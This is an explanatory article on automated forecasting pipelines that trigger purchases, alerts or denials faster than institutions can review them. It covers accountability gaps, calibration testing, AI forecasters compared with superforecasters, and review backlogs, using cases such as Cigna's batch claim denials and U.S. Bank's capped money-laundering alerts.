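# Automated forecasts that trigger action faster than institutions can review them: accountability gaps and safeguards

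## How a forecast comes to trigger action without a human decision

An automated forecasting pipeline is software that turns data into forecasts and passes them to a rule that can start an action, with few or no human steps. A forecast is an estimate of a future quantity or event, such as next week's sales or the chance of a flood, based on past observations. Forecasts have long served as advice to managers, who decided what to do about the numbers analysts produced. In a pipeline, the forecast triggers the purchase, alert or refusal directly. This saves labour and often time, but the pipeline can act, and can change its own model, before the institution in charge has checked the results or settled who is accountable for them.

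### From sales records to a purchase order

The German retailer Otto introduced automatic ordering in 2006, at first for goods it sources directly, according to the trade publication InternetRetailing. BusinessMirror's *One German company's gamble on artificial intelligence* (2017) reports that by then Otto's forecasting software drew on about 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables, including searches on Otto's website and the weather. It bought around 200,000 items a month from other companies' brands with no human intervention. The article says Otto left people out because the forecasts had proved reliable (a claim that needs separate testing) and because no person could scrutinise so many products, colours and sizes.

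The second reason is partly cost. At one minute per item, reviewing a month's purchases would take about 3,300 hours, the full working time of about twenty buyers. A large retailer could employ that many, but it would lose much of the saving, and a minute's glance at each item might not catch many errors.

For example, a hypothetical shop has 140 kettles in stock and needs enough to last fourteen days.

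| Step | What the software does | What a buyer or planner used to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects sales, prices and current stock | Which records to trust, which odd weeks to leave out |
| Model | Fits a model of demand to the records | Which method suits this product |
| Forecast | Expects sales of 120 in fourteen days, with a 31% chance of more than 140 | Whether the numbers look plausible |
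| Decision rule | Compares the 31% with a threshold of 10% | Whether the risk of running out justifies an order |
| Action | Sends the supplier an order for 46 kettles | Whether to sign, and for how many |
| Outcome | Records what sells and what stays on the shelf | Whether the purchase was a mistake |
| Update | Refits the model to the new records | Whether to change the method or the rule |

Suppose the model describes fourteen-day demand by a bell curve with a mean of 120 kettles and a standard deviation of 40. The stock of 140 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so there is a 31% chance that demand will exceed it. The decision rule, the written statement of what happens when a forecast reaches a given value, has a threshold of 10%, so the software orders more kettles whenever the chance of running out is at least that high. It orders enough to bring the chance down to 5%. That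 takes a stock of 120 + 1.645 × 40, or about 186 kettles, so the software orders 46 to add to the 140 it has. If the stock had been 172, the chance of running out would have been just under 10%, and the software would not have placed an order.

Someone chose the 10% and the 5% once, perhaps years ago and perhaps for the whole catalogue, and that choice has determined every order since.

Choosing a model remained specialist work longer than the other steps. A forecaster would plot the data, pick methods that might work, and compare them by cross-validation, which tests each method on data held back from it. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) presents an open-source tool in which a language model runs that whole cycle. It computes diagnostics such as trend and seasonality, proposes candidate models starting with simple ones, tests them, selects the best performer and issues the forecast.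 It can also explain its choices in plain language on request. This is an improvement over a model that gives no explanation, but it is not a safeguard if the pipeline runs without anyone asking.

### Who decides, and when a person can step in

The 31% figure alone does not determine whether the shop buys kettles. A cautious owner would order at that figure, and an owner short of cash might wait. Zhiwei Zhu writes in *Forecasting by Design*, an online textbook from Purdue University's business school, that "models do not decide—systems do." Zhu compares a model to a hospital monitor, which displays a heart rate continuously but does not determine who responds, at what reading, or how to treat false alarms.

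His template for a good decision rule asks for a measurable quantity, a threshold, a number of periods, an action, a named owner and a review date. In his example, a vice president authorises a 10% expansion of capacity if one forecast exceeds 120 units for two consecutive weeks and the upper end of its uncertainty range stays above 125. He contrasts this with "increase inventory if demand seems high", which no one can measure or govern. But the precision that makes a rule governable also makes it easy to automate. Software cannot carry out the vague instruction, because somebody has to judge what "high" means, but it can carry out the precise one once the company removes the need for the vice president's approval.

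Two arrangements keep a person involved. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, so the order for 46 kettles waits for a buyer's approval. With a human on the loop, the order goes out automatically, but a buyer monitors the system and can intervene, for instance by cancelling the order before the supplier ships it. Otto's system ordered 200,000 items a month without a buyer's approval, though a buyer may have been monitoring it.

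How much a buyer can achieve by monitoring orders depends on timing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The paper treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical window. For the kettles, that window closes when the supplier stops accepting cancellations. If the supplier confirms within two seconds and cancels nothing, the buyer can only watch the order go through.

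### The worry about speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the general problem long before retailers automated their ordering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He worried that a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, when criticism can no longer prevent harm. Human slowness can therefore nullify human control, just as a driver who reacts too late hits a wall. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of a machine must develop in step with its performance.

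Wiener added that being able to halt a machine, for example with a stop switch, is not enough, because people also need to know that they should. He compared the situation to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their body. His industrial example, which resembles the kettle shop, is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner is bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

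The owner could have inspected the warehouse on any afternoon in those six months. The example works because evidence of the mistake arrived more slowly than the bottles. "Too fast" therefore has to mean too fast relative to something, and in stock ordering the slow part is often the outcome. A shop may order kettles daily and need a season to discover that they aren't selling. Wiener attributed the danger to the mismatch between two time scales and thought it would arise whichever party was faster. He argued from analogy and gave no measurements of how often this happens.

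Zhu raises the same worry about organisations that use AI in forecasting, naming the risks as "analysis without ownership, speed without reflection, and automation without accountability." In the shop, these would be a demand forecast that no one in particular takes responsibility for, a model that refits every night while no one reads the rule for years, and a standing order that no manager has to defend. Zhu writes as a teacher, illustrates the risks mostly with an invented retailer, and does not estimate how common they are.

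Zhu's last chapter ends with an unresolved problem. An organisation may run hundreds of forecasts across products, regions and time horizons, all updating continuously and often disagreeing. Their thresholds may then conflict, and ownership may become unclear. Suppose the shop's demand forecast triggers an order for kettles in the morning, and a forecast of warehouse space triggers a clearance discount on kettles in the afternoon. Both rules worked as written, but the shop is buying kettles at full price and selling them at a loss. Among 300 forecasts, 44,850 pairs could conflict in this way. The chapter also describes a Dutch planning agency that held a structured discussion whenever its projections diverged materially. That method suits a body with quarterly reviews and a handful of flood projections, but hundreds of forecasts updating hourly would require more meetings than staff could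 attend.

According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, the mismatch arises because producing one more automated output takes almost no resources, while accounting for it properly requires someone to attend to the particular case. The post proposes asking which mechanisms for explaining, stopping and correcting a system would grow with it if its use grew a hundredfold. This argument is strongest where each person affected can claim an individual explanation, as with a refused benefit. It is weaker for a shop's kettle orders, which can be checked by sampling, so the reviewing staff need not grow in proportion to the orders.

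### What it means to answer for an action

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties or actually follow, but they must be possible; otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word for anything admirable in an organisation, and an observer can test whether a relationship meets it.

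Openness alone does not meet this standard. If the kettle shop published every order on a screen that all its staff could see, but gave no one the task of asking about the orders, there would still be no forum. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires the actor to explain after the fact. He treats it as one form of control among several. A stop switch is a different form, because it directs conduct without requiring anyone to justify it.

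Suppose the kettles pile up and the finance committee summons the head of purchasing. If she set the threshold, the committee can ask why she chose 10%, find her reasons poor and cut her bonus, which meets every element of the definition. But if the 10% was the software's default, a contractor connected the update step and she took the job in the spring, she can report what happened, but very little of it was her conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes organisational conduct as often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The software cannot be held accountable in her place, because a bad judgement has no consequences for it.

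An accountability gap exists when an action causes harm and no forum can make any person or body answer for it. (Philosophers' "responsibility gap" is a related idea about who deserves blame.) There is not always a gap when many people contributed to the harm. Bovens notes that a forum can hold the organisation or its head to account without establishing who did what inside it. The supplier can sue the shop for an unpaid invoice without knowing who wrote the rule. But the gap may remain inside the shop, where somebody would have to correct the threshold.

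### Three failures with different remedies

People who complain about automated systems acting faster than their owners can review them often conflate three failures. An institution can have any one of these without the others.

*Action before review* occurs when an action takes effect before anyone can examine it. The Stanford post describes how software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, can merge several decision points into one continuous run, so that by the time a person sees the result, it is too late to intervene. Someone can still be accountable for the action. If the head of purchasing chose to let orders go out unreviewed and must defend that choice to the committee, the shop still has someone who answers for the orders, even though it has given up control over them before they go out.

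In an *empty review*, a person examines the output, or is supposed to, but the review makes no difference. One cause is haste. The Stanford post cites reports that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Another cause is deference. The EDPS holds that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool that Durham police in England deployed in 2017 to forecast reoffending. Officers frequently followed the tool's ratings when deciding on custody or rehabilitation. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of deference, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which the tool was wrong. A third cause is lack of power. When the exams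 regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied it. More time would not have helped that group, though it would have helped the Cigna doctors if they had used it.

*Unanswered harm* is the accountability gap, and it can occur even when decisions are slow. A committee can take a year over a decision and still divide it among so many people that no one has to defend the result. Slowing a pipeline therefore does not close the gap, and a named owner may still have too little time to intervene.

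### Why forecasting has drawn less scrutiny

Forecasts of demand or staffing seldom provoke the kind of public argument that credit scores, facial recognition and crime predictions have provoked. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts about the harms forecasting can cause. The experts came from universities and from fields such as supply chains, public health and humanitarian work. The researchers sorted the answers by hand and, separately, with a language model, checking its quotations against the transcripts. The harms ranged from physical injury and lost services to breaches of rights and damage to democratic life.

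They suggest several reasons for the neglect. Forecasting happens in private, where outside researchers cannot study it. It mostly concerns aggregates, so harm is spread thinly and no single person has enough at stake to complain. It also uses less personal data, so it may attract less attention from regulators, and the press has covered it less. The researchers call these "tentative hypotheses", and their interviews did not test them. The cases above offer some support for the point about aggregates, since the police tool, the exam grades and the insurance claims all concerned identifiable people with a grievance, while the 46 surplus kettles did not. Thinly spread harm can still add up. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues report a Google data scientist's view that flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of the retailer Target's Canadian business, which lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores.

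One expert interviewed for the study had seen people so taken with producing forecasts that they gave little thought to their use. Another said that users tend to read the single predicted figure and ignore the range of uncertainty. The study classes that remark under over-reliance on automation, but an automated pipeline can take account of uncertainty that a hurried reader would miss. The kettle rule acts on the 31% chance of running out, which comes from the spread of possible sales. A buyer who looked only at expected sales of 120 would have seen 140 kettles in stock and ordered none.

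## Testing whether a forecast is accurate enough to act on

The kettle shop placed its order because the software put the chance of running out at 31%. The result from one fortnight can't show whether that figure was right, because either outcome is consistent with a 31% chance. To test the forecasts, the shop has to compare many of them with what happened. Otto's claim that its forecasts had proved reliable needs the same kind of test.

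### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the software gives each of a set of products a 30% chance of running out, about 30% of them should run out. Calibration is not enough by itself. If 16% of products run out in an average fortnight, software that gives every product a 16% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the shop cannot use its forecasts to decide which products to order.

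The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish products that will run out from those that won't. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 31% forecast scores (0.31 − 1)² = 0.476 if the kettles run out and (0.31 − 0)² = 0.096 if they don't. The overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems that use language models, lists the Brier score among the proper scoring rules, which discourage unjustified confidence. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 31% can expect the best score by saying 31%.

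Suppose the shop collects 1,000 forecasts, each for one product over one fortnight.

| Products | Forecast chance of running out | Number of forecasts | Ran out | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 5% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0.273 |
| Other products with a low forecast | 5% | 750 | 25 (3%) | 0.033 |
| Other products with a high forecast | 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.240 |
| All | | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 0.086 |

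The software gave the heaters a 5% chance of running out, but they ran out 30% of the time. Because 5% is below the shop's threshold of 10%, the software ordered none of them. The forecasts still look excellent as a whole. Of the 800 products given a 5% chance, 40 ran out, which is 5%, and the overall score of 0.086 is much better than the 0.134 the shop would get by giving every product the average rate of 16%. Correcting the heater forecasts to 30% would improve the overall score only to 0.083, so a manager comparing two versions of the model by their averages would hardly notice the fault.

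The average score also doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. An error in a forecast raises the expected Brier score by the square of the error. A forecast of 8% where the true chance is 12% adds 0.0016 and stops an order that the rule should have placed. A forecast of 60% where the true chance is 90% adds 0.09, over fifty times as much, even though the shop places the order either way.

Real tests also show that a model with a good average score can be weak on one class of question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 overall and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, both better than the 0.216 for a constant forecast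 at the average rate. On geopolitics, however, Opus 4.6 did much worse, scoring 0.229 against 0.102 for Opus 4.1. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 34 geopolitical questions, but an institution that switched models based on the overall scores would not have seen it.

Crowds of human forecasters have a similar problem. An October 2026 analysis of about one million questions and contracts found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

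### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Statistical models work well for forecasting kettle sales because the shop has years of sales records. Institutions have mostly relied on people to forecast one-off events, such as whether a government will pass a regulation. Companies now offer language-model systems as an alternative. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government.

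The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half generated automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty because the humans and the current AI systems answered different questions.

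In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. They projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, early in that interval, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. xAI's two submissions had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14.

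These p-values are the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. High values mean the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it, because a small or noisy test can produce high values even when accuracy differs. The institute noted that many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially and concluded that the results fit equal accuracy better than AI superiority.

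On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AIs came second and fifth. One Texan built the winner and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to the newspaper, the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head tests.

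Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of its questions for AI bots. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots and chose the ten-bot opposing team by results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not affect which bots were selected. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team averaged −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that the gap had shrunk to −0.26 (p = 0.935). Individual professionals did better than the team score suggests, and four of the ten beat every bot.

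AI forecasts are also quick and cheap. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used FutureSearch's system to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast, 7%, cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times. On Alexander's question, Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. That agreement is reassuring but weak evidence of accuracy, because forecasters can share the same mistake and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

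### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement. It objects that forecasts from improving machines are being compared with a human baseline from July 2024. The superforecasters in that baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and update them. The company also considers many of the questions too easy to settle from databases, citing one about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

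Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts in an earlier survey by the institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed to the number of AI attempts: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

The institute had already listed the baseline's age as a caveat and acknowledged that the statistical link to 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters and updated questions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the baseline from another round of the same design would also go out of date. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism of the old baseline is sound. Still, the baseline's age does not explain the whole result, because the Pros and bots on Metaculus answered the same questions in the same season and also finished almost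 level.

Another objection is that entrants on ForecastBench's market questions, both AI systems and superforecasters, saw a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores of 527 entrants as of August. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. Because a few of 527 entrants will look good by luck, Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and none then demonstrably beat the price.

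ForecastBench's index gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to one who always answers 50%. Submitting the market price unchanged would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Each beats the price when tested alone, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus considers the separate tests fair because other people had singled out both entrants beforehand. The best forecasters therefore probably improve on the price, while most entrants make it less accurate.

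The institute had already disclosed that models with access to the price do better, and it publishes a leaderboard that excludes them. It told Dominus that it scores tournament entrants against the market price on the due date because they can use tools to look things up. Dominus accepts the institute's claim but objects to how others use the number. Using the price is also a sensible way to forecast. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the market's and has a language model review any large disagreement. Bastani and colleagues reported that this improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

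An institution's own questions rarely have a market price. No one trades contracts on whether a particular shop will run out of heaters. The institute ran its baseline models, which lack the tournament entrants' tools, on the same market questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. A system with search tools should do better, but its leaderboard rank does not show how much better.

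Sellers of forecasting systems may offer backtests, in which the system "forecasts" events that have already happened. Xu and colleagues describe two ways the answers can leak into a backtest. First, the input data may contain later information. If a shop corrects January's sales figures in March, a model tested on the corrected figures has better data than it would have had in January. Second, a language model may have learned the outcome from its training text. Instructing it to ignore what it knows does not solve this problem, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. Start-ups reasonably use backtests to try out changes quickly, but only a forecast made before the outcome is free of both leaks.

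Many policy decisions need conditional or causal forecasts, which researchers have tested less. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, and a causal forecast estimates what an action would change. Suppose the shop notices that kettles rarely run out in months when it cuts their price. If it cuts prices only when demand is weak, the pattern does not show that kettles would stay in stock if it cut the price at other times. An institution deciding whether to close schools during an epidemic faces the same problem, because closures tend to happen when infections are already rising.

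In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark and, for causal questions, were using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the difference. Researchers can't rerun a real epidemic this way, and skill at the game may not carry over to forecasting one.

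### Systems that bet on their own forecasts

Some AI forecasters already bet on their own predictions. FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, an American prediction market, when its system's forecast differs from the market price. For example, the system might give an event a 60% chance when a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. Each contract then has an expected profit of 10 cents before fees if the 60% is right, but an expected loss equal to the fees if the market's 50% is right.

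The reported profits vary widely. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio, initially worth $100,000, had grown by 6% since June. It also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Astral Codex Ten relays a founder's claim to have beaten the stock market by 25%, and notes that this could be luck. The Kalshi ranking is the closest to an outside check because it compares the account with others on the exchange. The 25% figure comes only from the founder. None of these results is a controlled test of accuracy like the Metaculus comparison, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

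Even a genuine profit is weak evidence that a system would be accurate on an institution's questions, because a trader can skip any market where the system has no advantage. The shop has to decide how many heaters to stock even if it can't forecast demand. Astral Codex Ten explains that a bot can search hundreds of markets each week for mispriced contracts, which a human of equal skill doesn't have time to do. The developer who made $1.94 million did not expect to repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits. Preseen also failed to reach the top five in the September cup.

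Mantic's co-founder told the news agency AFP that some customers use its system when making trading decisions.

### A trial in which the pipeline cannot act

The institution can run a more relevant test on its own questions. The shop would have the software forecast every product each fortnight and record the orders it would have placed, while buyers keep deciding without seeing its output. The software must store each forecast before the outcome is known. The shop should fix the model version, the threshold and the passing standard in advance, or staff may be tempted to adjust the standard to fit the results. If it tries twenty models and picks the best, it should test that model again on new forecasts, because part of its lead is probably due to luck.

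The shop should compare the software's score with that of a simple baseline, such as the product's average rate of running out, last year's sales for the same fortnight, or the buyers' own estimates. If the software receives a market price or a buyer's estimate as an input, the shop should also score that number unchanged, as Dominus did with the market price. An expensive system can fail to beat these baselines. Xu and colleagues describe classical statistical models as strong, low-cost baselines for numerical forecasts. They also cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

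Next, the shop should check calibration separately for forecasts near the threshold and for each class of products where errors would be costly. It should choose the classes before seeing the results, because if it checks enough groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance. Small classes will take longer to check, because the shop needs about 150 independent forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 10% from a forecast of 5%, assuming it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the fault.

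Independent tests of a forecast are hard to get because one event can affect many outcomes. If one cold week sells out 150 kinds of heater, the shop has one test of its demand forecasts rather than 150. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar problem with forecasts of AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. Some experts think those misses may amount to one large error because AI capabilities are correlated.

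The length of the trial therefore depends on how often the important events occur. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system, so that enough questions have resolved. Dominus reports that even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. Fifty days in spring might be enough to test the shop's kettle forecasts, but testing its heater forecasts requires a winter.

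Recorded outcomes can also mislead during the trial. Suppose the software gives a heater a 40% chance of running out, and a buyer independently orders more. The heater stays in stock, so the forecast looks wrong. The shop should compare demand with the stock it held when the software made the forecast. If the heater does sell out, sales understate demand because they omit customers who found none left. The shop may have to count enquiries or failed online searches to estimate that missing demand.

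The main argument against a trial is that it delays use of the software. If the software is better than the buyers, each month without it means avoidable shortages, and in the case of a storm warning, people could die. The trial also cannot show how the forecasts would change the outcome once the pipeline acts on them, and passing it does not guarantee that the forecasts will stay accurate. Nor does it test whether buyers would improve the forecasts by adjusting them, because buyers do not see the forecasts during the trial.

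Forecasts of rare events are even harder to test. A river authority that sees two serious floods in thirty years will probably see none in a six-month trial. The trial can still reveal broken sensors, missing data and too many false alarms, but evidence that the system can forecast a serious flood will have to come mostly from backtests, which risk letting the system use information from after the forecast date.

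## Comparing the pipeline's speed with the time review takes

Once the software passes its trial and starts placing orders, buyers can still catch its mistakes if they check each order before the supplier stops accepting cancellations. To find out whether buyers have enough time, the shop has to measure how long both the pipeline and the review take.

### Timing one order

The pipeline's time runs from the arrival of new data to the action. Review time runs from the action until the institution has noticed it, examined it and decided what to do. Suppose the kettle shop's software receives the day's sales records at 2:00 a.m. and sends the supplier an order 40 seconds later. A buyer notices the order at 9:10, examines it for 20 minutes, then waits until 11:00 for the head of purchasing to agree to cancel it. Review therefore took about nine hours, compared with 40 seconds for the pipeline.

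Examining the order takes only 20 minutes of the nine hours, so reading orders faster would barely help. The shop would gain far more from an earlier alert, or from letting the buyer cancel without asking. Nine hours is fast enough if the supplier accepts cancellations until noon, but not if it stops at 8:00 a.m. The shop should compare its slowest reviews with the supplier's deadline, because an average of nine hours can include orders that wait all weekend.

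Software logs record when an order went out, but usually nobody records when a person noticed it. The shop can measure the delay by planting a faulty order and timing how long someone takes to cancel it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. It also recommends tracking how long cases have waited, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour, and how long each approval takes.

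No common standard exists for such measures. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that technical researchers measure errors and bias, but governance researchers do not measure oversight or redress.

Review can also take longer as software does more of the work. The records of an AI agent's activity are long, dense and spread across components that may change or disappear, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). If the kettle software overwrites its stock figures every night, a buyer could spend the whole morning working out which figures it had used at 2:00 a.m. Storing the inputs with each order would avoid that.

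### Checking one order and reconsidering the system

Someone can cancel the kettle order without learning why the software placed it. If the 10% threshold is wrong for kettles, the software will keep using it until someone has collected several months of orders, tested other thresholds and had a new one approved.

A false earthquake alarm shows how much the two kinds of review can differ in speed. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the automated warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), reported a nonexistent magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on to something sturdy. The agency removed the event from its website moments later, according to Graff (2025) in the New York Times. Working out what had gone wrong took much longer. USGS (2026) published an analysis forty days after the alert and still called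 it preliminary. Three seismic stations had sent false readings because of a communications fault, a fourth had a broken instrument, and a fifth had picked up local noise. Safeguards in the software should have stopped the alert but did not.

Financial regulators set separate deadlines for these tasks. EU rules for exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, require real-time monitoring to produce alerts within five seconds. For investment firms, *General Organisational Requirements*, part of the British text of an EU-derived regulation on algorithmic trading, also requires slower checks. A firm's surveillance system must be able to produce alerts about possible market manipulation by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. Each year, the firm must also validate its algorithms and the arrangements for approving them.

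An institution needs to review both individual cases and overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every case turns into rubber-stamping at high volume, while reviewing only overall results reveals harm to individuals late. For example, average sales figures could look healthy for months while one small branch built up a surplus of kettles.

### When flags arrive faster than reviewers can clear them

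Suppose the shop grows into a chain whose software makes 4,000 forecasts a day. The software flags the 3% that lead to unusually large or odd orders, and a buyer must approve these 120 orders before they go out. At 20 minutes each, they need 40 hours of review a day. Four buyers who each spend six hours a day on this work have 24 hours, enough to review 72 orders, so the backlog grows by 48 orders a day. After 20 working days it reaches 960, and a new order at the back of the queue waits more than 13 working days.

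If the orders went out at once and the buyers checked them afterwards, the backlog would not delay the orders, but a buyer would discover a mistake 13 days after the supplier had shipped the goods.

Seven buyers could keep up on an ordinary day, but with almost no time to spare. The table shows what happens after one day with twice the usual number of flags, perhaps because of a heatwave.

| Buyers | Orders they can clear in a day | Left over after a day with 240 flags | Ordinary days needed to catch up |
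|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 168 | Never |
| 7 | 126 | 114 | 19 |
| 8 | 144 | 96 | 4 |
| 10 | 180 | 60 | 1 |

Adding an eighth buyer cuts the recovery time from nineteen days to four, though on most days the extra buyer will seem unnecessary. The trading regulation addresses a similar problem by requiring firms to test their systems and controls each year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

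Forecasting systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The second system was probably better at identifying its doubtful answers. At 4,000 forecasts a day, that difference would mean 384 more reviews a day, enough to occupy about 21 buyers full time. The chain should therefore measure the review workload during the trial, before it chooses a system.

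### What institutions do about the backlog

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer and, when cases exceed it, adding delay, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff. These responses all cost money or slow the pipeline. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that institutions will often skip the checking instead. That prediction comes from a theoretical model, but there are documented cases of institutions shortening reviews, suppressing flags and approving work by default.

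#### Shorter reviews

In an extreme case, doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. According to ProPublica, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours in total. On its internal dashboards, Cigna allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later report republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have needed about 80 doctors working full time.

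Cigna had previously paid many small claims without review because a proper review could cost more than the claim. The new process made these claims cheap to deny and was not meant to clear a queue. Cigna (2023) disputes ProPublica's account and describes the process as simple software that matches billing codes to published policies and speeds up payments to doctors. The company also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

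A patient may have to spend months contesting a claim that an insurer denied quickly. One man appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, lost, and then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so most wrong denials probably never got a closer review.

#### Fewer flags

U.S. Bank used software to search transactions for signs of money laundering, but it capped the number of alerts the software produced, which reduced the number of cases its investigators saw. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, describes the results in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). For much of the period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. Staff tested the caps by investigating samples of transactions that had fallen just below them. In the year to November 2011, on average, half of these transactions proved suspicious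 enough to report to the authorities. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014.

A later review of only part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. The authorities imposed a $185 million penalty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank's parent company accepted that staffing levels had determined the caps.

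A threshold has to depend partly on how much time reviewers have, because they can't investigate everything. But the bank's tests showed that the cases just below its threshold were well worth investigating. The retail chain could run the same test by having buyers examine a random sample of unflagged orders each week. If the buyers would have cancelled many of these orders, the chain is flagging too few.

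#### Approval by default

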